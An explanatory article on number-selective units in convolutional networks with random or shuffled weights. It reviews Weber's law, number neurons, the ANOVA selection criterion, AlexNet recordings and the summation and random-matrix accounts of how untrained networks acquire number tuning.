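# Number-selective units in randomly initialized convolutional networks

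## Number sense, number neurons and the test for number-selective units

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that processes images using layers of simple computing elements called units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, normally come from training on many examples. In 2021 a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) reported that some units respond most strongly to images with a particular number of items, even when the network is untrained and its weights are random. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021) presents the result as a clue to how newborn animals could have a feeling for number before any visual experience. Other researchers dispute both the finding and this interpretation. The dispute is about how to decide whether a unit is selective for number, and the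 procedure for deciding this came from neuroscience.

### Numerosity and Weber's law

Numerosity is the number of items in a visual scene, treated as something an observer can perceive without counting. Number sense is the ability to tell numerosities apart approximately, without counting or symbols, as when a person glances at two flocks of birds and sees that one has more birds. Other animals have this ability too, and *The Sense of Number in Fish*, a review, cites evidence for it in mammals, amphibians, reptiles, birds and fish.

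Libertus and Brannon, in *Behavioral and Neural Basis of Number Sense in Infancy*, describe number discrimination in adult humans and other animals as governed by Weber's law, under which the ratio between two numbers determines how easily an observer can tell them apart. Telling 8 dots from 16 is therefore as easy as telling 16 from 32, since both pairs have a ratio of 1:2. Telling 16 from 24 is harder than telling 8 from 16, although both pairs differ by 8 dots. Psychologists describe the same pattern as a distance effect, in which performance improves as two numbers move further apart, and a size effect, in which performance for a fixed gap worsens as the numbers grow.

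The ratio limit also applies to infants, who need a larger ratio than adults to tell two numbers apart. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed babies arrays with one number of dots until they lost interest, and then changed the number. The babies looked longer after a change from 8 dots to 16 but not after a change from 8 to 12. In later experiments, infants also distinguished 16 from 32 but not 16 from 24, so the smallest ratio that a six-month-old can detect seems to lie between 1.5 and 2. Infants may process very small sets differently. Xu and Spelke discuss an earlier experiment by Starkey and Cooper, in which infants told small sets apart but failed with larger sets in the same ratio. Starkey and Cooper explained this by a special mechanism for sets of three or fewer.

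### Number neurons and their tuning curves

A number neuron is a brain cell that fires most for one numerosity and less the further the number of items is from it. The numerosity with the highest average response is the cell's preferred numerosity, and a plot of average response against numerosity is its tuning curve. Researchers have recorded such cells in monkeys, crows and humans, including animals never trained to judge number.

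On an ordinary number line these tuning curves are lopsided, falling steeply toward smaller numbers and gently toward larger ones, and they widen as the preferred numerosity rises. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, they become roughly symmetric and about equally wide. A simple formula for such a curve, with p as the preferred numerosity and σ as the width measured in doublings, is

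r(n) = exp( −(log₂ n − log₂ p)² / 2σ² ).

If σ is 1, a cell with a preferred numerosity of 8 responds at 61% of its maximum to 4 or 16 dots and at 84% to 12 dots, although 4 and 12 are equally far from 8. A cell with a preferred numerosity of 16 responds at 61% to 8 or 32 dots. The first cell's response therefore drops as much from 8 to 16 dots as the second cell's does from 16 to 32, which is how a population of such cells could produce Weber's law in behavior.

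### How a convolutional network turns an image into responses

The basic operation slides a filter, a small block of weights, across the image. A lecture from Georgia Tech uses an image of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, and a filter of 5 × 5 × 3, which has 75 weights. At each position, the program multiplies each weight by the image value beneath it and adds up the 75 products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The program then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 32 × 32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so the result is a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called a feature map.

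Every value in the map is computed with the same 75 weights, which are called shared weights for this reason. A filter for vertical edges can therefore detect them anywhere in the picture. With six filters, the layer produces six feature maps, and the next layer takes all six as its input, just as this one took the three color values. In this literature, a unit is one output value of a layer, at one position in one feature map, and is treated as the counterpart of a neuron. The six maps together contain 4,704 units, computed with only 450 weights.

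After filtering, the network rectifies the sums. It usually does this with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of filtering layers would be equivalent to a single one. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which divide each feature map into small patches and keep only the largest value (or the average) of each. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the responses less sensitive to exact position. It also makes a unit a few layers up depend on a much larger part of the image than a unit at the bottom. This matters for number because a unit whose input covers only a corner of the image cannot reflect how many dots the whole image contains.

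Most work on untrained networks uses AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, the filters measure 11 × 11 in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 3 × 3 in the other three, with max-pooling after the first, second and fifth. The fifth convolutional layer, called "conv5", has 43,264 units according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, which correspond to 256 feature maps of 13 × 13. Researchers who use AlexNet as a model of the brain usually record from conv5. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*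 explains this choice by presuming that the layer corresponds to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects.

### Two ways of making an untrained network

Training usually starts from random weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues, for example, drew the initial values of AlexNet's filters from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and then trained the network. The most direct way to obtain an untrained network is to set the weights randomly and skip the training. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* does this, drawing the weights of every convolutional layer from a Gaussian distribution under a standard initialization scheme. Each new draw gives a different network with the same architecture, so an experimenter can repeat a measurement over many draws to see how much the result depends on the particular draw.

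The alternative is to scramble a trained network. Jang, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, took a trained AlexNet and randomly permuted the filter weights within each convolutional layer. Shuffling keeps all the weight values in a layer, so their average, their spread, the balance of positive and negative values and the share of unusually large ones stay the same. But it destroys the arrangement that training produced. A filter for vertical edges might have negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right. After the shuffle, its weights are a random sample from the whole layer and no longer form an edge. Shuffling also destroys the fit between one layer's filters and the next layer's.

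A shuffled network is therefore untrained in a weaker sense than one with newly drawn random weights. It contains no learned visual features, but training produced the distribution of its weights, and that distribution could affect the responses. Researchers can also keep the distribution without keeping the exact values. In a companion study of face-selective units, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek, Jang and colleagues (2020) drew new random weights from the distribution found in a trained AlexNet. They could then narrow that distribution to see when the selectivity faded.

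### The 2019 experiment

The method for finding number-selective units in networks comes from a study of a trained network. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) asked whether a network built to recognize objects would develop units resembling number neurons as a by-product. They built their own network, which took images of 224 × 224 pixels and had eight convolutional layers and five max-pooling layers. The last convolutional layer had 768 feature maps of 7 × 7 units, or 37,632 units in total. They chose the filter sizes so that each unit in this layer drew on the entire image. The layers used ReLU and a normalization step that divided each unit's response by a measure of the activity of units at the same position in neighboring feature maps, to imitate how nearby neurons inhibit one another.

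They trained this network on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, going through the full set ten times. It then classified 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. The training never rewarded the network for judging number correctly. In this literature, a network trained on a task other than number is called a pretrained network.

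Nasr and colleagues next removed the part of the network that assigned categories, presented images of dots to the rest, and recorded the responses of the last layer. The images showed 16 numerosities: 1 and every even number from 2 to 30. Images with more dots usually also have more of other visual properties, such as ink and edges, and a unit could respond to any of these instead of to number. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three stimulus sets, each of which held different visual properties constant while numerosity varied. Using several such sets is the standard control in animal experiments.

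In the standard set, the dots were circles with a radius of about 7 pixels, placed at random. Because all dots were about the same size, their total area grew in proportion to their number, from about 150 pixels for one dot to about 4,600 for thirty.

The area-and-density set fixed the total area of the dots at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between pairs of dots at 90 to 100 pixels. Individual dots must then shrink as their number rises, but their total contour length still increases. If the dots in an image are equal in size, their combined circumference grows with the square root of their number, so thirty dots have about five and a half times the contour length of one dot.

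The shape-and-hull set mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. It also held constant the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the items. For numerosities above 4, the hull was a pentagon of fixed circumference.

The researchers generated seven different images for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set, for a total of 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 images. They took the sample size from earlier experiments on monkeys, although a network can be tested without the limits that an animal's patience and the life of a recording place on the number of trials.

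### The ANOVA criterion

Each unit thus had 336 responses, and Nasr and colleagues put each unit's responses through a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), the same test that neurophysiologists had used on monkey and human neurons. The analysis describes the response to the k-th image with numerosity i from stimulus set j as a sum:

response = overall mean + effect of numerosity i + effect of set j + interaction of i and j + scatter.

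The scatter is the variation among the seven images that share both numerosity and set. For each of the three effects, the test compares the variation the effect accounts for with the scatter and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the effect did not exist. A unit counts as number-selective if its p-value for numerosity is below 0.01 and neither stimulus set nor the interaction has a significant effect. Jang and colleagues state the second condition as p > 0.01 for both.

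The test relies heavily on the interaction term to exclude units that respond to something other than number. For example, if a unit responds only to total area, its response rises as dots are added in the standard set but stays flat in the area-and-density set. Numerosity then appears to matter in one set but not the other, which is an interaction, so the unit should fail the test. A unit that responds to number itself should give the same curve in all three sets.

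This reasoning depends on the test having enough data to detect the interaction. Two of the criterion's three conditions are met when the analysis finds no significant effect, and an analysis with only seven images per condition will miss weak effects. A unit that is modestly influenced by stimulus set can therefore meet the criterion. The criterion also doesn't restrict the shape of the curve or require a peak. Every curve has a highest point, so every unit that passes is assigned a preferred numerosity. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) used essentially the same criterion six years later, although others had by then found that the number of selective units falls as the number of test images rises.

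### What passed the test

Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met the criterion. If the responses had been pure noise of the kind the analysis assumes, about 1% of units, or some 370, would have passed by chance. The actual count is nearly ten times that, so such noise is a poor explanation, although rectified responses, many of them exactly zero, fit the analysis's assumptions badly. The 3,601 units are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the 49 units in each feature map share one filter.

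Preferred numerosities covered the whole range from 1 to 30, but unevenly. Most units (2,804, or 78%) preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6, and only 89 preferred a number between 18 and 24. The count rose again to 133 units at 30. Part of that rise may come from the edge of the range, since a unit whose response would have kept growing beyond 30 also has its highest measured response there. The researchers saw a similar bias toward small numbers in the monkey neurons they used for comparison.

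Nasr and colleagues examined the shape of the tuning by averaging the curves of all units with the same preferred numerosity. These averages are bound to peak, because every curve in a group has its maximum at the same number, so their widths are more informative. The researchers fitted symmetric Gaussian curves on a linear scale, two power scales (square root and, approximately, cube root) and a logarithmic scale. All three compressed scales fitted better than the linear one, but none fitted significantly better than the others. The width of the curves grew with preferred numerosity on the linear scale (a correlation of 0.96) but showed no significant trend on the logarithmic scale. The tuning was therefore compressed, like that of real number neurons, although the fits alone do not show that the scale is logarithmic.

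Older models of number perception built number detectors out of monotonic units, whose response only rises or only falls as numerosity grows. Nasr and colleagues, who call these summation units, found few of them: 0.5% of the last layer, and 0.9% and 2.3% of the two layers before it. Setting the responses of these units to zero left the proportion of tuned units and their average tuning curves largely unchanged, and the researchers concluded that the network did not need monotonic units to develop number detectors. But their definition was narrow. A unit had to pass the ANOVA criterion, have a preferred numerosity of 1 or 30, and have a tuning curve reasonably close to a straight line. A unit whose response rose steadily with number but also varied with stimulus set did not count as monotonic, so its responses would not have been set to zero.

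To test whether the selective units carried usable information, the researchers fed the units' responses to pairs of images into a small additional network and trained it to decide whether the two images had the same number of dots. They kept the original network's weights fixed. The small network was right 81% of the time on new images, compared with 50% for guessing, and its errors showed both the distance effect and the size effect. On error trials, the units' average response to their preferred numerosity was only 91% of its level on correct trials, a drop that also occurs in monkeys. Removing the monotonic units lowered accuracy from 81% to 77%. Because the small network learned from examples labeled by number, the 81% measures what a trained network can extract from the selective units and does not show that the original network used number.

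Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can arise as a by-product of exposure to natural images. They also concluded that it rests on mechanisms inherent to the visual system, which could explain why newborns and wild animals have a number sense. These conclusions are hard to reconcile because newborns have seen almost no natural images, while the network had been trained on more than a million labeled photographs, ten times over. The selectivity might have come from visual features the network learned from those photographs, or it might have been present before training because of the architecture, with its shared filters, rectification and pooling. The researchers did not report testing the network with its initial random weights.

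## Recordings from units in untrained networks

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Kim, Jang, Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights, showed it images of dots and looked for number-selective units in conv5. These units made up 8.52% of the layer, close to the 9.6% that Nasr and colleagues had found in a network trained on photographs.

### The untrained AlexNet

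In their 2021 study, Kim and colleagues randomly initialized the filter weights in every convolutional layer, so neither the weights nor their distribution came from training. They found number-selective units in this network. The same group had already found such units in its shuffled AlexNet, which it tested on three stimulus sets with 1 to 30 items. It reported that result in a short abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, which includes a figure of individual units' tuning curves.

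The 8.52% of units that were number-selective amount to about 3,690 of the layer's 43,264. If the responses were pure noise of the kind the ANOVA assumes, about 430 units would pass the test. The excess is as large as in the trained network, and the same cautions apply, including that a few of conv5's 256 filters could account for most of the selective units.

The similarity between 8.52% and 9.6% is also weak evidence that training makes little difference, because the two experiments differ in architecture as well as in training. Each unit that Nasr and colleagues recorded drew on the entire image, but AlexNet's conv5 units do not, and this difference matters especially for number. AlexNet's first-layer filters move in steps of four pixels, and its pooling windows move in steps of two positions. These steps and the filter sizes limit a conv5 unit's input to a window of at most 163 × 163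 pixels in a 227 × 227 image. A unit at the center of a feature map therefore receives input from about half of the image, and a unit in a corner from about a fifth.

Suppose an image contains 16 dots, each equally likely to fall anywhere. The central unit's window will contain about 8 of them on average, but often as few as 6 or as many as 10. The unit's average response can still vary with the total, because images with more dots usually have more dots in the window, but its response to any one image depends heavily on where the dots fall. A conv5 unit can therefore have a preferred numerosity even though its response does not reliably indicate how many dots a particular image contains. A good estimate requires combining units from different positions.

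### The likeness to monkey neurons

According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the units followed the Weber–Fechner law, as number neurons in animals do. This law extends Weber's law from telling numbers apart to a scale of perceived number. If the smallest detectable increase is a fixed fraction w of the current number, each detectable step multiplies the number by 1 + w. Starting from one item, s steps lead to n = (1 + w)^s items, and therefore

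s = log n / log(1 + w).

Perceived number, measured in detectable steps, grows with the logarithm of actual number. An observer who notices a change only when the number doubles (w = 1) has four steps between 1 and 16 but only one between 16 and 32.

Such tuning curves widen on a linear scale as the preferred numerosity increases, which makes them hard to measure at large numbers. For the Gaussian curve given earlier, with σ = 1, the response stays above half its maximum from p/2.26 to 2.26p. A unit that prefers 4 dots responds above half its maximum from about 2 to 9 dots, and a unit that prefers 16 does so from about 7 to 36. Experiments of this kind usually stop at 30 dots, which cuts off part of the second curve. For units with large preferred numerosities, width estimates therefore depend mostly on the lower side of the curve.

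Units in untrained networks can be compared directly with neurons recorded in monkeys that judged numbers from 1 to 30. Cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were tuned to numerosities across this whole range. A compressed scale best described both the cells' tuning and the animals' judgments.

In another experiment, which comes closer to an untrained network, two monkeys learned to discriminate colors but never learned to judge number. On a test of number, they scored 44% and 59%, neither distinguishable from guessing. The researchers recorded from 238 neurons in a parietal area and 268 in the prefrontal cortex while the monkeys attended to color, and some of these neurons were still selective for number.

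These monkeys had not been trained in number, but their neurons could have become number-selective through a lifetime of ordinary visual experience. A network with random weights excludes this possibility, so it provides a stricter test of whether selectivity needs experience, although only for an artificial system.

Researchers compare conv5 with the inferior temporal cortex, but the monkey recordings come from prefrontal and parietal areas. The units and the neurons have similarly shaped tuning curves, which makes the network a possible model of how number neurons arise. However, different circuits can produce curves of the same shape, so the group's explanation, a random combination of rising and falling responses in earlier layers, needs separate evidence in the brain.

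### Whether the preferred numerosity is stable

Even a noisy unit receives a preferred numerosity, so Kim and colleagues checked whether the preference stayed the same when the images changed. They found that it was consistent across new images of the same type and across stimulus types.

Researchers can test whether a unit's peak is an accident of the original sample by measuring its responses to new images of the same type. If the responses were noise and the experiment used 16 numerosities, the peaks from two independent samples would match about one time in sixteen. Consistent peaks are therefore better evidence of real tuning than the ANOVA alone, which uses the same responses to select units and assign their preferences.

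Checking for agreement across stimulus types helps expose units that respond to a property that varies with number, rather than to number itself. For example, a unit might respond most when the total circumference of the dots is about 175 pixels. In the standard stimulus set of Nasr and colleagues, where each dot has a radius of about 7 pixels, 4 dots produce this circumference. In their area-and-density set, where the dots have a fixed total area of 1,200 pixels, 2 dots produce it. The unit's preferred numerosity would therefore change from 4 to 2, showing that it does not respond to number.

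The check is much weaker at some other numbers. A unit that responds most to a total outline length of 350 pixels would respond most to 8 dots in both sets, because 8 standard dots happen to have a total area of about 1,200 pixels, which makes the dots nearly the same size in the two sets. A unit whose response rises with outline length would also pass, since its response would be highest at 30 dots in both sets. For such units, a stable preferred numerosity doesn't rule out a response to contour, so the experimenter has to compare the full response curves.

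Kim and colleagues also varied the size, rotation angle and color of the items, and the units still responded more strongly to their preferred numerosity than to others. A random network would not necessarily do this. A first-layer filter has separate weights for red, green and blue, so changing the color changes its output, and a random filter has no symmetry that would keep its output the same under rotation. But the finding only concerns which number produces the strongest response. A unit could respond twice as strongly to large items as to small ones and still have its peak at the same number.

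### Comparing two numbers

The group next asked whether the selective units carried enough information to judge which of two images had more items. An untrained network has no output that stands for "more" or "fewer", so this kind of task needs an additional classifier trained on labeled examples. KAIST Breakthroughs reports that the units' responses supported the comparison even when number conflicted with the total area or size of the items.

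Conflicting pairs reveal whether a classifier relies on area. Suppose one image has 8 dots with a radius of 10 pixels and the other has 16 dots with a radius of 6. The second image has twice as many dots but only 72% of the total area. A classifier that chose the image with the larger area would get this pair wrong, and over many such pairs it would score below 50%. A classifier that succeeds on conflicting pairs therefore can't be judging by total area alone.

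The task does not rule out every other cue. In the same example, the total contour length is about 503 pixels for the 8 large dots and 603 for the 16 small ones, so a classifier that relied on contour length would answer correctly. *KAIST Breakthroughs* concludes from the task that the units encode abstract number independently of other visual cues. Pairs in which number conflicts with area and size are not enough to support that conclusion, because contour length can still agree with number.

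The task also differs from the one Nasr and colleagues gave their trained network, which was to decide whether two images had the same number of dots. A single unit whose response rose steadily with number would be enough to decide which image has more, because the classifier could choose the image that produced the larger response. This comparison therefore does not require units with a preferred numerosity in the middle of the range. Good performance shows that the responses contain information about the order of numbers, but is not evidence that this information comes from peaked tuning.

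### Finding selective units and showing that a network uses them

Kim and colleagues' recordings show that an untrained network can contain units that pass the ANOVA criterion. It is less clear whether these units are evidence of anything specific to number, because number may be only one of many properties for which large random networks have selective units. The same group reported face-selective units in untrained networks, and researchers have also reported units in a randomly initialized AlexNet that respond to comparisons between the numbers of white and black dots. A large random network computes tens of thousands of different functions of an image, so a search among them may find some that follow almost any simple visual property.

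Showing that a network uses its selective units requires intervening on them. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found units in a network trained to recognize objects that responded most to images with no items and progressively less as the number of items grew. Removing these units specifically impaired the network's judgments of zero, which is evidence that those judgments depended on them.

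Removing the number-selective units from an untrained network cannot impair its judgment of number, because it makes no such judgment until a researcher adds a classifier and trains it. Removing the units could then show whether the classifier depends on them, but that dependence would come from the classifier's training. The random network has no later stage that has learned to treat these units differently from the other 91% of the layer.

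## How random weights can produce a preferred number

An untrained network is not built to favor 5 dots over 4 or 6, yet some of its units respond most to 5. Kim and colleagues traced such peaks to monotonic units in earlier layers, some of which respond more as dots are added and others less. In this account, called the summation model, a later unit adds up both kinds of input with random weights. It responds most to few dots if the inputs that decrease with added dots dominate the sum, and to many dots if the inputs that increase dominate. If the two are closer to balance, its response can peak somewhere in between. KAIST Breakthroughs attributes the tuning to random variation in the feedforward connections, which carry signals from one layer to the next.

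### How a random filter comes to rise or fall with number

Each first-layer filter in AlexNet has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. Its output over a uniform gray patch is the patch's brightness multiplied by the sum of the weights. If the weights are random with an average of zero, this sum is positive for about half the filters and negative for the rest.

Suppose the images show white dots on a black background. Image programs commonly subtract an average brightness from every pixel before the first layer, which makes black negative and white positive, say −0.5 and +0.5. A filter whose weights add up to 10 then gives −5 on the background and +5 inside a white dot that fills the patch. Rectification turns the −5 into zero, so this filter outputs zero everywhere on a blank image, and each added dot makes its output positive at more positions. A filter whose weights add up to −10 gives 5 everywhere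 on a blank image, and each added dot reduces its output to zero at some positions. A unit in a later layer that sums the first filter's outputs with positive weights will respond more as dots are added, and one that sums the second filter's outputs the same way will respond less.

In this example, the units whose activity falls as dots are added depend on how the image is coded. If the black background were coded as zero and the network had no bias terms, a blank image would produce zero activity in every unit, so no unit could start out active and become less active as dots covered the background.

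Rectification also makes the two filters provide different information. Without it, the second filter's output would be the first one's with the sign reversed. In a network with no nonlinear step, each added dot of the same size would change a unit's average response by about the same amount. The average response plotted against the number of dots would then be a straight line, which cannot peak between its ends.

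The example explains responses to white area more easily than responses to number. If the total area of the dots were held constant, the outputs of both filters would change little as dots were added. But random filters also respond to the edges of dots, and the total length of edge would still grow with number. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that networks with only basic high-frequency filters, which respond to fine detail such as edges, discriminate numerosity remarkably well. Very simple filters can therefore provide a signal that rises with number, although that signal may mostly reflect edges.

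### A worked example of the balance

An invented example shows how the balance of two inputs sets the peak. It is only an illustration, and AlexNet's own curves are less regular. Place the numbers from 1 to 30 on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 to 1:

x = ln n / ln 30.

One dot is at x = 0 and thirty dots are at x = 1. Let the falling input be √(1 − x) and the rising input √x. A later unit that gives them the weights a and b has the response

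r = a√(1 − x) + b√x.

For positive weights, the slope of this curve is b/(2√x) − a/(2√(1 − x)). It is zero where b²(1 − x) = a²x, so the response peaks at

x = b² / (a² + b²),

and the preferred numerosity is 30 raised to this power.

| Weights | x at the peak | Preferred numerosity | Response to 1 dot | Response at the peak | Response to 30 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 0.2 | about 2 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
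| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | about 5.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 0.8 | about 15 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 |

The peaks are low. With equal weights, the highest response is only 41% above the response at either end. A threshold would sharpen the curve. If the unit subtracted 1 from the sum before rectifying it, 1 dot and 30 dots would produce no response, while the numbers between them still would.

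The example depends on the curvature of the inputs. If the inputs were the straight lines 1 − x and x, their weighted sum would be another straight line, a + (b − a)x. Its highest point would be at 1 dot if a were larger and at 30 dots if b were larger, and no choice of weights could move it to the middle. The inputs must also bulge upward, as the square-root curves do. If they sag, as (1 − x)² and x² do, their sum with positive weights is lowest in the middle and highest at one of the ends.

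Rectification can supply the nonlinearity needed for a peak when the inputs are otherwise linear. For example, one input might equal x and another max(0, x − 0.5), which stays at zero up to about 5.5 dots and then rises. With weights of 1 and −2, their weighted sum rises until x = 0.5 and then falls back to zero at x = 1. A network with negative weights can therefore produce a peaked unit from inputs that never decrease with number.

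The logarithmic scale in these formulas is an assumption, so the example cannot explain why tuning in networks and animals is compressed. It shows only that inputs without peaks can produce a response that has one.

### Why random weights give many different peaks

In the original AlexNet, a conv5 unit adds up 1,728 inputs from 3 × 3 positions in 192 feature maps. Even with this many random weights, the balance differs from unit to unit because the weights scatter around zero.

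Suppose that 100 of a unit's inputs follow the falling curve from the example and 100 follow the rising one, and that the weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the sum of the weights on the falling inputs and b the sum of the weights on the rising inputs. Each sum is typically about 10 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The position of the peak depends only on the ratio of a to b. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, a and b would typically be about 100 in size, but their ratio would vary as widely as before, and so would the position of the peak.

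A unit's preferred number also depends on the signs of a and b, and each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of the units. If both sums are positive, the response peaks inside the range. If a is positive and b is negative, the response falls steadily and is highest at 1 dot. If a is negative and b is positive, it is highest at 30. If both are negative, rectification sets the response to zero. Of the units that respond, a third therefore have a peak inside the range, a third prefer 1 and a third prefer 30.

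Even the peaks inside the range cluster toward its ends. With Gaussian weights, only 23% of these peaks fall between 3 and 10 dots, which covers 35% of the logarithmic scale. The trained network of Nasr and colleagues also had an excess of units that preferred 30, but the edge of the tested range may explain part of that excess.

### Evidence from connections and from a simulation

If the summation model is right, units that prefer small numbers should receive their strongest input from falling units in the layer before, and units that prefer large numbers should receive it from rising ones. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their untrained AlexNet. They also simulated the model on its own, connecting rising and falling inputs to output units with random weights, and obtained output units tuned to various numbers.

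The pattern in the connections follows partly from how a conv5 unit's response is calculated, which is as the rectified sum of its weighted inputs. A unit that responds most to one or two dots must therefore have positive weights on inputs that are stronger for one or two dots, or negative weights on inputs that are stronger for thirty dots.

The simulation is more informative because it shows that monotonic inputs and random weights are enough to produce tuned units. But it can't show that AlexNet's tuned units arise this way. The layer before conv5 has already been through several rounds of random summation, so it may already contain tuned units whose tuning conv5 passes on.

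Silencing the monotonic units would test the summation model more directly. When Nasr and colleagues did this in their trained network, the tuning remained, but this is only weak evidence against the model because they defined monotonic units narrowly.

The model also implies that the exact distribution of the weights should matter little, as long as they vary around zero. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) tested the architecture of Nasr and colleagues with random weights drawn from either a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1 or a normal distribution centered on zero. Both gave average tuning curves with a single peak, which agrees with the model. The support is weak, because averages of this kind always peak, and fewer units passed the ANOVA criterion as Zhang and Wu added test images.

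### Numbers as steps in a random sequence

Randomness can also produce number tuning in a network that never receives an image. Hannagan, Nieder and colleagues (2017), in *A random-matrix theory of the number sense*, represent each number as a vector, a list of the activity of every unit in a population. Their basic model has 900 units arranged along a line. A fixed matrix M holds the strengths of the connections between them, and multiplying the vector for one number by M gives the vector for the next:

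S(k+1) = [M S(k) + ε]₊ / ‖[M S(k) + ε]₊‖.

Here S(k) is the vector for the number k, and ε is small random noise. The brackets with the plus sign stand for rectification, and the division keeps the vector's length at 1. Because M is the same at every step, multiplying by it represents adding one in the model.

Each entry of M is a Gaussian random number, scaled down exponentially with the distance between the two units it connects. With the default settings, the typical connection strength falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 30 units of distance. In the starting vector, which stands for zero, only the leftmost tenth of the units is active. Each multiplication by M spreads the activity further along the line. A unit may become active after a few steps and then lose activity as the pattern changes, and the step at which its activity peaks is its preferred numerosity.

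Apart from the noise and the rectification, this procedure is the power method, also called von Mises iteration. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix brings it closer to a fixed pattern, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The vector therefore changes less with each step, so the states for neighboring large numbers are more alike than those for neighboring small numbers.

In the simulations of Hannagan and colleagues, the dissimilarity of two number states grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers, as Weber's law requires. A straight line accounted for 95% of the variation in the model and 93% in neurons recorded from monkeys. Convergence alone would not produce this result. If the remaining distance to the final pattern shrank by 10% at each step, the states for 10 and 20 would lie 2.5 times as far apart as the states for 1 and 2,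 although both pairs have the same ratio. The fit to Weber's law is therefore a finding about these simulations, which covered numbers up to 30. In the basic model, the fit was best when the reach of the connections was close to the square root of the number of units.

As with the monkey neurons, more of the model's units prefer the lowest and highest numbers tested than the numbers in between. Classifiers trained to pick the larger of two number states between 1 and 4 performed above chance on pairs between 5 and 9, and monkeys trained on small numbers generalize similarly. Random multiplication can produce an ordered sequence because each state is a little closer to the final pattern than the one before.

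The theory also led to a new prediction that some units should peak at more than one number, because the vectors oscillate as they converge. Hannagan and colleagues looked for neurons with more than one peak in existing monkey recordings. They counted a neuron as having a second peak if its firing did not differ significantly between two numbers but was significantly lower for numbers between them. Of the number neurons, 10.6% met this condition, compared with 4.6% of units in the basic model and 3.4% in a more realistic version with separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

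Hannagan and colleagues regard the multi-peaked neurons in the recordings as strong support for their theory, but both models produced fewer than half as many such units. The summation model also allows for these neurons, since a random sum of several rectified inputs can rise and fall more than once, so their existence does not favor either theory.

The theories differ most in what they leave unexplained. In the random-matrix theory, a number is the count of multiplications since the starting state. Dot size and density cannot influence the result because there are no dots, but the theory does not explain how the sight of five dots would activate the fifth state. It also requires the network to pass through every smaller number first, whereas recorded neurons respond no later to larger numbers than to smaller ones. Hannagan and colleagues suggest that the brain might run through the sequence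 before birth and only later associate its states with things seen or heard. The summation model does not require this later association, because its units respond to images from the start. However, it has no equivalent of adding one, and nothing in it links the units for 5 to the units for 6.

### Units for proportion and difference

Neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys can respond selectively to a proportion between two quantities. In *Comparison of visual quantities in untrained neural networks*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that a network with random weights also contains single units selective for the proportion between two visual quantities, and others selective for the difference.

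*Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks* (Choi, 2022), a conference abstract on the same work, describes the mechanism. The researchers showed images of white and black dots to a randomly initialized AlexNet. Separate populations of units responded to a specific proportion or a specific difference, whatever the total number of dots. In the preceding layer, some responses increased with the number of white dots and others with the number of black dots. When the researchers combined these responses using random weights, both proportion and difference units appeared. In a theoretical model, the shape and concavity of the response curves determined which type resulted. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Researchers*, a news report on the 2023 study, also mentions a role for the type of nonlinearity.

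The square-root curves from the worked example show why concavity matters. Let W be the number of white dots, B the number of black dots, N their total and P = W/N the proportion of white dots. A unit that adds √W and √B with weights a and b has the response

r = a√W + b√B = √N (a√P + b√(1 − P)).

For positive weights and any fixed total, the response peaks at P = a²/(a² + b²). A unit with equal weights responds most to images that are half white, and a unit with a = 2b responds most to images that are 80% white. Quadrupling the number of dots doubles the response but doesn't change the preferred proportion. If the inputs instead increase linearly, weights of 1 and −1 give a response equal to the difference, W − B.

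### Whether the explanation is specific to number

The formula for a preferred proportion has the same form as that for a preferred number, with P in place of the logarithmic scale x. The same sum would give a unit a preferred total area, contour length or brightness, provided that some earlier units' responses increased with that quantity and others' decreased, along suitably curved lines. The summation model therefore explains why peaked responses should be common in a random network, but not why some of them should be tuned to number.

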